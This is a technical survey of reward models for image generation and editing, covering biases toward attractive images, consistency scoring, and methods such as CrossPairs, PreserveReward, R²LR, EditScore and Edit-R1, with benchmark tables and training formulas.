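The remedy that worked better was to change the data. A CrossPair consists of one image and two descriptions. For a photo of a black mug with red liquid in it, training should give "a black mug with red liquid" a higher score than "a red mug with black liquid". Because the image is the same on both sides, a(x) cancels:

r(x, c₁) − r(x, c₂) = m(x, c₁) − m(x, c₂)

Giving sharp or colourful pictures higher scores no longer lowers the loss. The model could still use the wording as a shortcut if wrong descriptions tended to sound odd. The mug example avoids this because it comes from ColorSwap, a dataset that also contains the image for which the other description is correct.

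Su and colleagues made 37,444 CrossPairs from existing datasets, without new images or annotators. They changed a count by one, reversed relations such as left and right, or swapped attributes between objects. They then trained Qwen3-2B on a mix of these and about 120,000 of ImageReward's ordinary pairs.

| Qwen3-2B | Human votes | Average of eight tests | Composition (Winoground) | Position (WhatsUp) | Position (CV-Relation) | Counting (CV-Count) |
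|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.3 | 85.4 | 75.9 | 91.2 | 87.3 | 60.4 |
| Ordinary pairs only | 66.3 | 78.4 | 66.8 | 73.2 | 78.9 | 59.0 |
| With CrossPairs | 66.3 | 85.3 | 71.6 | 92.2 | 74.5 | 71.7 |

The average returned to its original level and the accuracy on votes didn't change. But counting ended up better than in the original VLM, composition regained only about half of what it had lost, and the score on one of the two position tests got worse.

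These tests have the same format as CrossPairs, so some of the improvement could come from familiarity with the format. MJ-Bench is a fairer check because it compares two images generated from the same prompt, with human labels for which fits better. Training on CrossPairs raised accuracy on MJ-Bench from 62.4% to 68.0%. For prompts about actions, accuracy rose 7 points, even though none of the pairs were designed to teach actions.

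Su and colleagues also tested whether the improvement came from the pairing or only from the extra data. They trained another version on the preference pairs plus the same sources rewritten as ordinary questions with written answers. This version averaged 82.2% on the visual tests and 65.2% on votes. More than half of the improvement in visual understanding therefore comes from training on these skills in any form, and the rest from presenting them as pairs.

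### Effect on generated images

Su and colleagues report that the reward model with CrossPairs also selected better images, with an average gain of 4.0% on GenEval from best-of-N selection. With 50 images per prompt, accuracy was 64.5% for the generator SD-Turbo and 78.1% for FLUX.1-Schnell. The 4.0% is roughly the lead over the average of seven other reward models, and the runners-up were only 2.1 and 2.4 points behind. On FLUX.1-Schnell, the runner-up was CLIP, which had done no better than guessing on WhatsUp. A reward model that does poorly on the one-image tests can therefore still be useful for selection, perhaps because GenEval also checks colours and whether objects are present.

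In reinforcement learning with DiffusionNFT, the average gain was 5.5%. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium reached 61.5% accuracy after 50 training iterations. The Flow-GRPO experiments started higher, at 63%, with the same model, because Su and colleagues deliberately used sampling settings that give poor images. They used 10 steps and no classifier-free guidance, a standard technique for making images follow the prompt more closely. The result is still useful for comparing rewards. With the reward model trained on ordinary pairs only, accuracy fell from about 46% at iteration 10 to about 39% at iteration 50, although the two reward models had given similar results in best-of-N selection. The better reading of images apparently did little harm to their beauty, since an aesthetic predictor gave the images from both training runs an average of 6.42.

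### Evidence for and against the explanation

*Position* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models on 300 prompts written to ask explicitly for unattractive features, such as poor lighting or clashing colours. Each model chose between an image with those features and a conventionally pretty image of the same scene. HPSv3 chose the image that fitted the prompt in only 38% of cases, compared with 91% for CLIP and 97% for BLIP. A large VLM supplied the correct answers, which agreed closely with human ratings.

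Another of their tests uses an image editor to change only the emotion in a picture of a happy person, which removes most other differences between the images. When the prompt specified anger, HPSv3 gave the angry version the higher score in 19% of cases, compared with 96% for BLIP. BLIP is a small, older network, so the task can't be too hard for a model like HPSv3. A learned bias toward cheerful pictures explains the result better. But training on human votes doesn't always have such a strong effect, as PickScore still chose correctly in 85% of the cases with unattractive features.

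Developers have run into the same bias in training. Lim and Gandelsman (2026) decided against HPSv3 as their main reward in *Learning Sampling Parameters for Diffusion Models* because it favoured attractive images that didn't follow the prompt. After Su and colleagues trained a generator on HPSv3, it produced a photorealistic portrait on a black background when asked for a flat vector logo on a white one. Ban and colleagues found a similar drift towards cinematic photorealism among 205 failures of their generator, whose reward included a preference model.

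*Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (Roy, Bhatia and Eger, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that votes aren't the only cause. Its benchmark pairs a correct image with a wrong one whose content is more familiar. One prompt describes a pond scene with an unspecified animal and a single small branch behind it. The correct image shows a cockroach and one branch, while the wrong one shows a cat and gets the branch wrong. The correct and wrong images have almost equal measured visual quality. People chose the correct image in 82% to 91% of cases, depending on the subject. PickScore scored the correct image higher in only 31% to 34% of cases and HPSv2 in 25% to 38%, but CLIP, which wasn't trained on votes, did just as badly at 25% to 32%. ImageReward, which was, did better at 48% to 62%.

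General VLMs also scored poorly, with Qwen3-VL-4B at 27% to 38% and GPT-5 at 51% to 56%. Roy and colleagues count ties as failures, which may explain some of the low scores if the judges often scored both images equally. Still, the bias towards familiar things probably comes from pretraining data, which often shows cats near ponds but rarely cockroaches. *Read It Back* (2026) uses a VLM as the reward without training it further, which avoids the damage from preference training but keeps any such bias the VLM already has.

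There are other ways to separate looks from content. *Seeing Through Preferences* (Bansal, Srivastava and Karande, 2026) does the reverse of CrossPairs. It takes an image people preferred and makes altered copies that keep most of its content but change its appearance, because comparing two very different pictures reveals little about why one won. It then uses the resulting pairs to train generators directly. For *EditHF-1M* (Xu, Duan and colleagues, 2026), annotators ranked edited images separately on quality, fit with the instruction and preservation of the original. This takes more human work than one overall vote, but it reveals the reason for a preference.

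### What the labels can't teach

Even a reward model that read images perfectly would be learning from preferences on which people disagree. Ma and colleagues put the average agreement among annotators at 59.9% for HPDv2 and 76.5% for their own dataset. People agree more on questions of fact. In *NegT2IBench* (2026), three people checked each image against statements about its content, and all three gave the same answer for 84.9% of the statements, though for only 70.2% of those saying that something is absent. Agreement also depends on who the annotators are. In *CROC* (2025), which also tests how well images match text, agreement on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect) was 0.60 among three in-house annotators but typically only 0.40 among crowd workers.

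Some of the disagreement is error and some is taste, and *When Preferences Diverge* (2025) points out that the two are hard to tell apart in crowd votes. People also disagree with themselves. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), one annotator who re-rated images after six months agreed only moderately with their earlier ratings (0.54 on a similar scale). But taste is partly predictable. *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (2026) tested pairs of images on which users had made opposite choices. A reward model that gives each image a single score can do no better than chance on these pairs. A model that also received a profile of the user correctly predicted 61.4% of the choices for users in its training data and 55.2% for new users.

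Disagreement among annotators also makes it hard to notice that a reward model misreads images. The best reward models predict about 67% of ImageReward's labels, which is roughly how often its annotators agreed. The two versions of Qwen3-2B, with and without CrossPairs, both scored 66.3% on those labels, although they were seven points apart in visual understanding.

Filtering can make the labels more consistent. Ma and colleagues kept only high-confidence pairs and accepted only annotators who matched a panel of professional artists on at least 16 of 20 test pairs. Guo and colleagues object that filtering discards the votes of people with unconventional taste. Filtering may also make the shortcut easier to learn, since people are likely to agree most when one picture is obviously better looking. Pick-a-Pic, the source of PickScore's votes, has a different bias because its voters are a self-selected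 online community, as *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (2026) notes. Their prompts and preferred styles may not be typical.

Votes also can't cover faults that weren't in the images people saw. The newest generator in HPDv2 is Stable Diffusion 2.0, and according to *FestDPO* (2026), the second version of Pick-a-Pic uses Stable Diffusion 2.1, Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 and variants of Stable Diffusion XL. Older reward models do much worse on newer images. PickScore predicted 79.8% of people's choices in HPDv2's test set but 65.6% in the test set of HPDv3, which Ma and colleagues built with newer generators. HPSv2's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 65.3%.

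A stronger VLM alone doesn't solve this. When Ma and colleagues trained the HPSv3 design on HPDv2 alone, it reached 66.6% on the newer test set, compared with 76.9% for the full model. Part of the full model's advantage may come from learning the habits of the annotators who also labelled the test set. Nearly half of HPSv3's training pairs come from the older collections, and the newer pairs contain no images from generators such as FLUX.2-dev, which developers now train with these rewards. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that reward models also tend to miss distorted objects. CrossPairs don't address that, because each pair has two descriptions of the same image.

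## Why is an edit harder to score than a generated image?

Unlike a generated image, an edit has to be compared with an original, and the reward model must determine which differences the user wanted. Suppose a photo shows a woman beside a blue car, and the instruction is "remove the woman beside the car". The result can fail in three ways.

Suppose the instruction is to remove a woman from a photo that also shows a blue car. If the woman is still there, the edit fails on instruction following, even if the photo looks fine and nothing else has changed. If she is gone but the car has turned grey, the edit fails on consistency, because the instruction didn't mention the car's colour. If she is gone and the car is still blue, but a smear covers the pavement where she stood, the edit fails on visual quality.

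Someone who saw only these outputs would notice the woman and the smear but not the grey car, because a grey car looks normal on its own. Judging consistency therefore requires comparing the output with the original image.

Counting changed pixels doesn't solve this. Removing the woman means inventing the wall behind her and deleting her shadow and her reflection in the car door, all of which would count as damage. *CoCoEdit* (2026) rewards pixel similarity outside a mask that marks the region to edit. This would catch the grey car, but every training image needs a mask, and if the mask covered only the woman, the reward would penalise the editor for removing her reflection.

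Consistency also applies to the edited object. *Edit-Compass & EditReward-Compass* (2026) checks separately whether the rest of the image stayed the same and whether the edited object kept the features it should. If the instruction is to make the woman wave, she should still have the same face.

### Doing nothing is perfectly consistent

An editor that returns the photo untouched gets full marks for consistency and usually for visual quality. *Trust Your Critic* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports how this affects training. Its reward model scored how well an edit carried out the instruction (E) and how consistent the result was with the original photo (C), both rescaled from 0 to 1. The reward was at first the average of the two, 0.5E + 0.5C.

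The untouched photo has E = 0 and C = 1, so it scores 0.5. A clumsy attempt that leaves the woman's arm behind and recolours the car might have E = 0.5 and C = 0.4, which scores 0.45. The editor, Qwen-Image-Edit-2509, learned to return images nearly identical to the input. Zhao and colleagues then multiplied the two parts, using E × (0.6 + 0.4C), so that the untouched photo scores 0 and the clumsy attempt 0.38. The table shows the results on GEdit-Bench, which scores edits from 0 to 10 and gives a low semantic score when the requested edit is missing.

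| Reward in training | Semantic score | Visual quality | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original editor) | 8.15 | 7.86 | 7.54 |
| 0.5E + 0.5C | 0.94 | 8.71 | 1.06 |
| 0.6E + 0.4C | 6.78 | 8.25 | 6.51 |
| E × (0.6 + 0.4C) | 8.25 | 8.20 | 7.84 |

The editor that changed almost nothing has the best visual quality in the table, presumably because the original photos looked good. Giving more weight to following the instruction helped, but the editor still ended up worse than before training.

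An editor can earn a high reward for preserving the input by leaving it unchanged. *ProductConsistency* (Khanna, Yadav and Singh, 2026) reports this problem with advertising images, where the editor has to place a product in a new scene without altering its label. One reward used features from an image encoder to compare the product in the input and output, and the editor learned to reproduce the input. Its product consistency score, as judged by GPT-5.1, rose from 8.46 to 9.09, but its aesthetics score, which also covered following the instruction, fell from 8.25 to 5.39. A reward that compared written descriptions of the product, combined with a check of the text on the product, avoided this problem and resulted in scores of 8.89 for product consistency and 8.34 for aesthetics.

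Leaving consistency out of the reward causes the opposite problem. In *SpatialReward*, Long, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained an editor with EditReward, a reward model that doesn't score consistency. The editor's GEdit-Bench score rose from 6.42 to 7.19, but in the paper's examples, the editor also changed parts of the image that the instruction didn't mention.

### General VLMs are weakest at comparing the images

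Luo and colleagues tested judges on pairs of edits that experts had ranked separately for instruction following and consistency. Their test set is labelled EditReward-Bench (Luo) here because another test set from 2025 has the same name. GPT-5 gave the better edit the higher score in 77.7% of the instruction-following pairs, but in only 66.9% of the consistency pairs. The open model Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 54.0% and 43.5%. Equal scores count as wrong, so accuracy can fall below 50%. GPT-5's consistency accuracy was lowest, at 53.8%, for edits that add, remove or replace something.

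Newer models follow instructions better but show the same gap. *Edit-Compass & EditReward-Compass* tested some of them on its own pairs. Its edits and judging instructions differ from Luo's, which makes the results harder to compare.

| Judge | Test set | Instruction following (%) | Consistency (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | EditReward-Bench (Luo) | 77.7 | 66.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | EditReward-Bench (Luo) | 70.3 | 56.0 |
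| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | EditReward-Bench (Luo) | 54.0 | 43.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | EditReward-Compass | 83.2 | 60.0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B with reasoning | EditReward-Compass | 79.6 | 56.6 |

On EditReward-Compass, visual quality was even harder for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 44.6%. EditReward, a much smaller model trained on human preferences, scored 63.7%.

Consistency is hard to score partly because the judge makes little use of the original image. Long and colleagues measured how a judge's attention, the weight it gives to each part of its input, spread over the original image in 776 edits. In a baseline judge, most of this attention fell on a few uninformative spots, so the judge was in effect rating the output alone. One such judge failed to detect that a doctor's mask had disappeared. When Long and colleagues trained a judge to draw boxes around the edited regions and refer to them in its reasoning,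 its attention spread out, and its overall accuracy on EditReward-Bench (Luo) rose from 74.3% to 77.8%. The change in attention may not have caused this gain, since the boxes also give the judge extra information about the edit.

The judge's accuracy also depends on its instructions. More detailed ones raised Qwen3-VL-8B's consistency accuracy on EditReward-Compass from 12.0% to 25.8%. Zhao and colleagues noticed that VLMs are better at listing the differences between two images than at judging an edit directly, so these models may detect more of the changes than their scores reflect.

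### PreserveReward

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PreserveReward*, built a reward model that judges only consistency. It reads the instruction and both images, writes an explanation and gives a score from 0 to 25. The training set contains 12,231 edits with reference scores. For each edit, the model assigns a probability p(s) to every possible score s, and training lowers the expected squared error against the reference score y:

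loss = Σ p(s) × ((s − y) / 25)²

If the reference score is 20 and the model's predictions are split evenly between 20 and 10, the loss is 0.08. But a low reference score doesn't identify the error, so if the editor changed a letter on the car's number plate, the model has to find that change itself.

Li and colleagues therefore added two teachers. Both are slowly updated copies of the reward model, which is why the method is called self-distillation, but their inputs show more detail. The local teacher receives matching close-ups from before and after the edit, such as the number plate in each image. The joint teacher receives the close-ups and the full images, so it can also assess whether a change belongs to the edit. For example, a vanished reflection looks like damage in a close-up of the car door, but the full images show that the edit removed the woman who was reflected there.

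The model in training, called the student, writes its explanation from the full images alone. The teachers read this text and, at each position, calculate how probable each possible next word is, given the information they have. Suppose the student has written "the number plate is" and its most probable next word is "unchanged". For a teacher with the close-up, the most probable word would be "different", and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. This teaches the student to find small changes without close-ups, which it doesn't receive after training.

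A teacher with a better view can still score inaccurately, so the method corrects the teachers' scores before the student learns from them. It shifts each teacher's probabilities just enough to bring the expected squared error to at most 0.01, which corresponds to an error of about 2.5 points on the 25-point scale. The teachers can also pull the student in a different direction from the reference scores. For each batch, the method compares each teacher's update with the update from the reference scores and uses only the teacher whose update aligns better. If both teachers' updates conflict with the reference update, it ignores both teachers.

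The larger version, built on Qwen3.8-27B, was right on 84.7% of pairs from EditReward-Bench (Luo), 84.6% from EditReward-Compass and 80.7% from EBench-18K. All three figures cover only consistency pairs, so they don't measure how well the model judges instruction following or visual quality.

| Judge (consistency pairs only, %) | EditReward-Bench (Luo) | EditReward-Compass | EBench-18K |
|---|---|---|---|
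| Qwen3.8-27B before training | 59.8 | 58.0 | 70.4 |
| EditScore-72B | 58.6 | 58.2 | 64.2 |
| Kimi-K3 | 76.9 | 75.7 | 78.1 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 82.7 | 79.7 | 77.9 |
| PreserveReward-27B | 84.7 | 84.6 | 80.7 |

The best general VLMs score nearly as well as PreserveReward, whose main advantage is that it is small enough to run during training. The scores in the table can be compared only with each other. Li and colleagues measured 73.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro on EditReward-Compass, while the EditReward-Compass paper reports 60.0%.

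Most of the improvement came from the reference scores. In the smaller version, built on Qwen3.5-9B, training on them alone raised accuracy on EditReward-Bench (Luo) from 39.8% to 67.3%. Adding the joint teacher raised it to 73.5%, and the full method reached 80.6%. Removing the correction of the teachers' scores from the full method lowered accuracy to 74.2%, and removing the choice between teachers lowered it to 75.9%.

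Li and colleagues then used the reward to train the editor Qwen-Image-2.1, with GPT-6.1-Sol judging the results. The score for avoiding unwanted changes rose from 8.86 to 8.99 out of 10 on GEdit-Bench v1, and from 8.83 to 9.02 on its successor. On KRIS-Bench, which tests edits that need knowledge or reasoning, consistency rose from 3.67 to 4.07 out of 5. Training with EditScore-72B instead lowered all three scores. But these scores measure only preservation, so an editor that made fewer changes of any kind would also score higher. The example images show that the trained editor still carries out instructions, but Li and colleagues report no scores for how well it does so.

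### R²LR and edits with a reference image

Some edits use a second picture as a reference, such as "replace the woman beside the car with the man in image 2". The judge then has to compare three images and answer a fourth question, whether the new man looks like the one in the reference. Checking each aspect separately can miss mistakes. *Visual Jev Rewards* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an image in which the right person holds the wrong dog while the right dog stands nearby.

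*R²LR* (Huang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found that general VLMs often give the same set of scores to very different edits. In one case, Qwen-VL gave 5 out of 5 on all four aspects to an edit that added a teddy bear, although the bear clearly differed from the one in the reference. Repeated scores can inflate a judge's measured accuracy when a test includes ties, because a judge that gives everything a 5 is counted as right whenever people rate two edits as equally consistent. Huang and colleagues therefore measured accuracy both on all 1,000 test pairs and on only those where people's scores differed.

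| Judge (average of four aspects, %) | All pairs | Pairs without human ties |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 39.8 | 24.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.9 | 53.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 53.3 | 56.4 |
| Reward model trained on uncorrected VLM scores | 54.4 | 71.6 |
| R²LR | 59.4 | 77.2 |

The last column somewhat favours the two trained reward models because it counts every tie as an error. Their scores have decimals and almost never tie, while the VLMs give only whole numbers from 0 to 5. Showing Qwen3-VL-32B two examples scored by people didn't fix this, and lowered its accuracy without ties to 19.8% because its scores drifted towards those in the examples.

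R²LR improves the scores used as training data. A large VLM, Qwen3-VL-235B, scored 300,000 edits, and people scored 20,000 of them, which took 40 to 50 working days and cost about $2,000 to $3,000. Huang and colleagues assume that each VLM score is either informative but biased, or a guess. If people would give an edit the score y, the probability that the VLM gives it m is

P(m | y) = ρ T(y, m) + (1 − ρ) G(m)

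Here ρ is the probability that the score is informative, T describes the VLM's usual bias, and G is the distribution of its guesses, which doesn't depend on y. The method estimates all three with the help of the human scores, and ρ varies with the instruction and the VLM's uncertainty. For each aspect, the VLM rescores the 5% of edits with the lowest ρ, this time with two similar human-scored examples. This recovered 24,251 edits, and the method discarded another 25,061 that remained unreliable or incomplete. It then corrects the bias in the remaining scores, so if the VLM tends to give a 3 where people give a 4, a 3 becomes a 4.

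Low estimates of ρ do identify less accurate scores. On held-out edits, the VLM's average error on a five-point scale was 1.78 points where ρ was lowest and 0.64 where it was highest. The bias correction helped less, reducing the average error from 1.17 to 0.99 points. In the table, a reward model trained on the uncorrected scores already reaches 71.6%, and the remaining improvement comes from the repairs and a new way of learning from ties.

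The repairs mattered more when Huang and colleagues used the rewards to train editors. GPT-5.6-Terra rated Qwen-Image at 2.92 out of 5 before training, 3.55 after training with the uncorrected reward and 4.37 with R²LR. Preservation of the original rose from 2.32 to 4.67 and instruction following from 3.02 to 4.41, so the editor hadn't just learned to copy its input. Both scores rose even though the reward was a plain average of the four aspects, much like the one that failed for Zhao and colleagues. In a small study, 20 people each rated ten cases, and the average rating rose from 2.15 before training to 2.64 with the uncorrected reward and 3.78 with R²LR.

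## How were reward models for editing made accurate enough to train with?

Commercial VLMs were too expensive to score every image during training, and the open ones weren't accurate enough. In September 2025, EditScore (Luo et al.) used a commercial model to score a fixed collection of edits once, then trained open models to imitate its judgments. Other developers have since used human preferences instead of a model's scores, or in addition to them.

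### EditScore's training data

Luo and colleagues started with a varied set of images and some sample instructions for each kind of edit, such as removing an object or changing text. They gave each image and some of the samples to the open model Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which generated new instructions of the same kind that suited the image. To avoid near-duplicates, an algorithm chose 1,000 examples per kind by repeatedly picking the one least like those already chosen.

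Five editors, drawn at random from a larger pool, then carried out each instruction. Different editors make different mistakes, so the reward model's training data covers a wider range of errors than one editor would produce. GPT-4.1 scored all the results and gave reasons for its scores.

Two filters removed unhelpful groups of five edits. The first dropped groups whose best edit scored badly, since no editor could carry out the instruction. The second dropped groups whose scores were all close together. On a 25-point scale, a group with scores between 2 and 4 should fail the first filter, a group with scores between 20 and 21 should fail the second, and a group with scores spread from 3 to 20 should pass both.

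The second filter may make the reward model worse at detecting small differences between images, because it removes many of the examples that could train this ability. The model needs it in online training, where all the images in a group come from the same editor and are often similar.

The finished dataset has 70,000 scored examples. Luo and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune Qwen2.5-VL models with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters on these examples. To train an editor, they prepared another 60,000 images with instructions but no scores.

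### How EditScore scores an edit

EditScore makes two separate judgments, each with a short written explanation followed by marks from 0 to 25. For semantic consistency, it compares the original and the edited image, and marks how well the edit carries out the instruction and how well it avoids unnecessary changes. Despite its name, this judgment therefore covers both instruction following and consistency. For perceptual quality, EditScore looks only at the edited image and marks how natural it looks and how free it is of visible errors. The final score is the geometric mean of the two:

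final score = √(semantic consistency × perceptual quality)

The geometric mean favours an edit that is mediocre on both criteria over one that is excellent on one and terrible on the other. An edit that gets 9 out of 10 on one criterion and 1 on the other has a geometric mean of 3, while an edit that gets 5 on both has a geometric mean of 5. An ordinary average would give both edits 5. The geometric mean also rewards the editing model more for raising the lower score. Raising the 1 to a 2 increases the geometric mean from 3 to 4.2, while raising the 9 to a 10 increases it only to 3.2.

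In one of Luo and colleagues' examples, the instruction was to remove a radiator and make a black and white cat brown. The edit removed the radiator but gave the cat ugly orange patches. EditScore gave the result 5 for perceptual quality and 22 for semantic consistency, which was too high because half of the instruction had failed. Combining the scores with a geometric mean limited the effect of this mistake, giving 10.5 out of 25 instead of the 13.5 that an ordinary average would give.

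It can also make a mistake worse. When the instruction was "Make the man handsome", the editor smoothed the man's skin slightly. EditScore detected no difference and gave 0 for semantic consistency, so the final score was 0 despite a 20 for perceptual quality.

Luo and colleagues tested two choices in this design, the range of the scale and the written reasons. The table shows each judge's accuracy on the 1,238 overall-quality pairs in EditReward-Bench (Luo).

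| Accuracy (%) | 0–10 | 0–20 | 0–25 | 0–30 | 0–25 without reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EditScore-7B | 60.5 | 65.7 | 65.9 | 62.9 | 62.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 69.1 | 70.1 | 70.5 | 68.9 | 69.5 |
| GPT-5 | 73.0 | 76.0 | 75.5 | not tested | 74.1 |

EditScore-7B's accuracy rose by 3.8 points, or about 47 more pairs judged correctly, when it wrote its reasons before the score. Reasons can affect the score only if the VLM writes them first.

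The scale from 0 to 25 did better than 0 to 10 and 0 to 30, but it beat 0 to 20 by only two or three pairs, and GPT-5 did slightly better with 0 to 20. A short scale probably does worse because it produces more ties, which this test counts as errors. Luo and colleagues say the 0 to 30 scale did worse because scores are harder to predict over a wider range.

### Self-ensembling

EditScore generates text partly at random, so its reasons and score can vary each time it evaluates the same edit. Self-ensembling runs it several times and averages the scores. If four runs give 14, 18, 16 and 20, the final score is 17. The table shows how this affects accuracy, and how many edits per second four H100 graphics processors can score.

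| Model | Runs per edit | Accuracy (%) | Edits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| EditScore-7B | 1 | 65.9 | 37.8 |
| EditScore-7B | 2 | 71.4 | 26.3 |
| EditScore-7B | 4 | 72.7 | 16.2 |
| EditScore-32B | 1 | 68.0 | 9.5 |
| EditScore-32B | 4 | 73.3 | 3.8 |
| EditScore-72B | 1 | 70.3 | 3.9 |
| EditScore-72B | 4 | 76.3 | 1.6 |

Four runs of the smallest model are more accurate than one run of the largest, and about four times as fast on the same hardware. They take only 2.3 times as long as one run of the smallest model, because it processes the images and the instruction once and reuses the result. They also need no extra memory for the model's weights.

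Luo and colleagues used EditScore-7B with four runs to train the editor OmniGen2. Each training step had 24 groups of 12 images, or 288 images. They report 576 reward queries per step, which would correspond to two judgments per image. Eight H100s processed these queries in about 18 seconds, roughly 20% of the step's time. At the rates in the table, EditScore-72B with four runs would take about three minutes, twice as long as the whole step takes with EditScore-7B.

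Part of the gain in accuracy probably comes from breaking ties. When two edits both get a 16, the pair counts as an error. Their averages over four runs will usually differ, and even random differences would put half of the tied pairs in the right order. The results for individual aspects fit this explanation. Four runs raised EditScore-7B's accuracy by 13 points on both instruction following and consistency, where each edit gets a single mark, but by only 7 points on overall quality, where the formula combines several marks and ties should be rarer.

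Averaging still helps training, because random variation in the scores pushes the policy in random directions. Averaging four independent runs halves the typical size of this variation.

The gains also vary by type of edit. Accuracy rose from 57.8% to 73.3% for changes to a person's pose or movement, and from 28.4% to a still poor 56.9% for making people in portraits more attractive. It fell from 86.0% to 79.1% for extracting an object from its background. Averaging can't correct an error that the model makes in every run, such as overlooking a subtle change to someone's skin.

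### What EditScore inherits from GPT-4.1

A model that learns from another model's scores treats that model's mistakes as correct answers. EditScore learned from GPT-4.1, which is less accurate at judging consistency (60.2%) than instruction following (67.3%). A single run of EditScore-72B has a similar gap (58.6% and 63.5%), and its accuracy on overall quality is almost the same as GPT-4.1's (70.3% and 70.5%). Self-ensembling, which averages scores from several runs, makes EditScore more accurate than GPT-4.1, but GPT-4.1's scores weren't averaged in that comparison.

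A more accurate teacher doesn't necessarily produce a more accurate reward model. Luo and colleagues trained two versions of EditScore-7B on the same edits, one with scores from GPT-4.1 and one with scores from GPT-5. GPT-5 was five points more accurate as a judge, but the two reward models were 63.7% and 63.8% accurate. Perhaps a model with 7 billion parameters can't learn the finer distinctions that GPT-5 makes.

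The spread of the reward models' scores did follow that of their teachers. The standard deviation was 3.3 for GPT-4.1 and 2.9 for GPT-5, compared with 2.9 and 2.5 for their respective reward models.

Errors that a reward model inherits from its teacher are hard to notice if the teacher also evaluates the trained editor. If GPT-4.1 misses a certain kind of damage, EditScore may learn to miss it too. In that case, training won't discourage the editor from causing the damage, and GPT-4.1 won't penalise it in the evaluation. A second judge reduces this risk, and Luo and colleagues also had GPT-5 rate the editors when they compared the two sets of labels. But GPT-5 may miss some of the same errors as GPT-4.1, so only human judgments can show whether the labels are right.

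### EditReward and Joint Reward Modeling

EditReward (Keming Wu and colleagues, 2025) learns from human preferences and uses a scoring head. According to Xu and colleagues, its dataset contains 200,000 pairs drawn from about 115,000 edits of 9,557 images. Six editors made the edits, which cover seven kinds of task.

Yang, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Reward Modeling*, kept the scoring head but also trained the model to explain its judgments. They took 200,000 examples from EditReward's training data and had GPT-5 write a critique of each edit. GPT-5 saw the score from the dataset and had to justify it, referring to specific regions of the image. A single VLM then learned two tasks at once, ranking the edits as people had and reproducing the critiques:

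loss = 0.3 × ranking loss + 0.7 × language loss

The ranking loss is the one from HPSv3. The language loss is low when the model assigns high probability to the words of GPT-5's critique. Both tasks use the same internal features, so learning to write "the shadow of the removed chair is still there" should make the features the scoring head uses more sensitive to leftover shadows. During reinforcement learning, the model outputs only the score, which should make it much faster than a model that writes its reasons, although Yang and colleagues give no timings.

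To find out what the critiques contribute, they trained the same model with other texts:

| Text in training | EditReward-Bench (Luo) (%) | MMRB2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None, ranking only | 79.2 | 65.2 |
| Critiques that belong to other edits | 68.3 | 59.2 |
| Short neutral descriptions of the edit | 82.3 | 67.1 |
| Critiques written without seeing the score | 84.0 | 68.2 |
| Critiques written to justify the score | 85.1 | 69.3 |

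Neutral descriptions provide about half of the improvement, so part of the benefit comes from having to describe what changed. Critiques of the wrong edits make results much worse, so extra text doesn't help regardless of its content.

The results also show how much the model depends on GPT-5's ability to identify relevant details in the images. Critiques that GPT-5 wrote without the score worked almost as well as those it wrote with the score, so most of their value must come from those details, not from reasons invented to fit the score. GPT-5's errors do less damage here than GPT-4.1's do in EditScore. They can affect which details the model focuses on, but the ranking loss still trains it to match human preferences.

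Joint Reward Modeling scores instruction following and visual quality but has no separate score for consistency. Its guidelines treat unrequested changes as a fault in instruction following. If the instruction is to remove a woman from a photo, the instruction-following score has to reflect both whether she is gone and whether a blue car in the photo is still blue, so a developer can't give consistency more weight.

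The model can still write critiques on request, and Yang and colleagues gave these to editing models as advice for a second attempt. For the 91 edits that had scored below 3 out of 10, the average score rose by 2.4 points. Some of this increase would have happened without the advice, because a second attempt at an unusually bad edit tends to be better.

### Edit-R1

Edit-R1 combines the two approaches. It learns from other models how to reason, then uses a small number of human preferences to correct its judgment. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Leveraging Verifier-Based Reinforcement Learning in Image Editing*.

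For each image and instruction, the VLM Seed-1.5-VL writes about ten yes-or-no questions covering what should change, what should stay the same and whether the result looks good. If the instruction is to make a girl's top red, the questions include whether the top is red and whether her hat is still light blue. The reward model answers each question, then gives a final score from 0 to 10. This score doesn't have to match the share of "yes" answers, because some failures matter more than others.

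The training data started with 200,000 images and instructions, half of which GPT-4o had selected for difficulty, such as needing several steps. Several editors used them to produce about two million edits. Various VLMs analyzed each edit, another VLM checked their answers to the questions, and only the most accurate analysis of each edit went into the training set. On the developers' own test pairs, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 68.9% after learning from reasoning alone and 75.4% with the questions and checks.

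The model still made errors, such as accepting that an object had "moved to the left" when it had barely moved. Guo and colleagues therefore collected about 10,000 pairs of edits in which people had chosen the better one. These choices don't show which reasoning is right, so the method uses the model's scores to infer it. The reward model judges each image in a pair several times, giving a score each time. A judgment of the preferred image gets a reward equal to the share of the rejected image's scores that its score exceeds. A judgment of the rejected image gets a reward equal to the share of the preferred image's scores that its score is below.

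Suppose the preferred image gets scores of 9, 7, 5 and 3 in four judgments, and the rejected image gets 8, 6, 4 and 2. The 9 is higher than all four of the rejected image's scores, so the judgment that gave it earns a reward of 1. The 7, 5 and 3 are higher than three, two and one of those scores, so their rewards are 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. Subtracting the mean reward of 0.625 gives advantages of +0.375, +0.125, −0.125 and −0.375. Training makes the reasoning that led to the 9 more probable and the reasoning that led to the 3 less probable. For the rejected image, it makes the reasoning that led to the 2 more probable. As in the method of Bai and colleagues, the reward stops growing once the gap between the two images' scores is wide enough.

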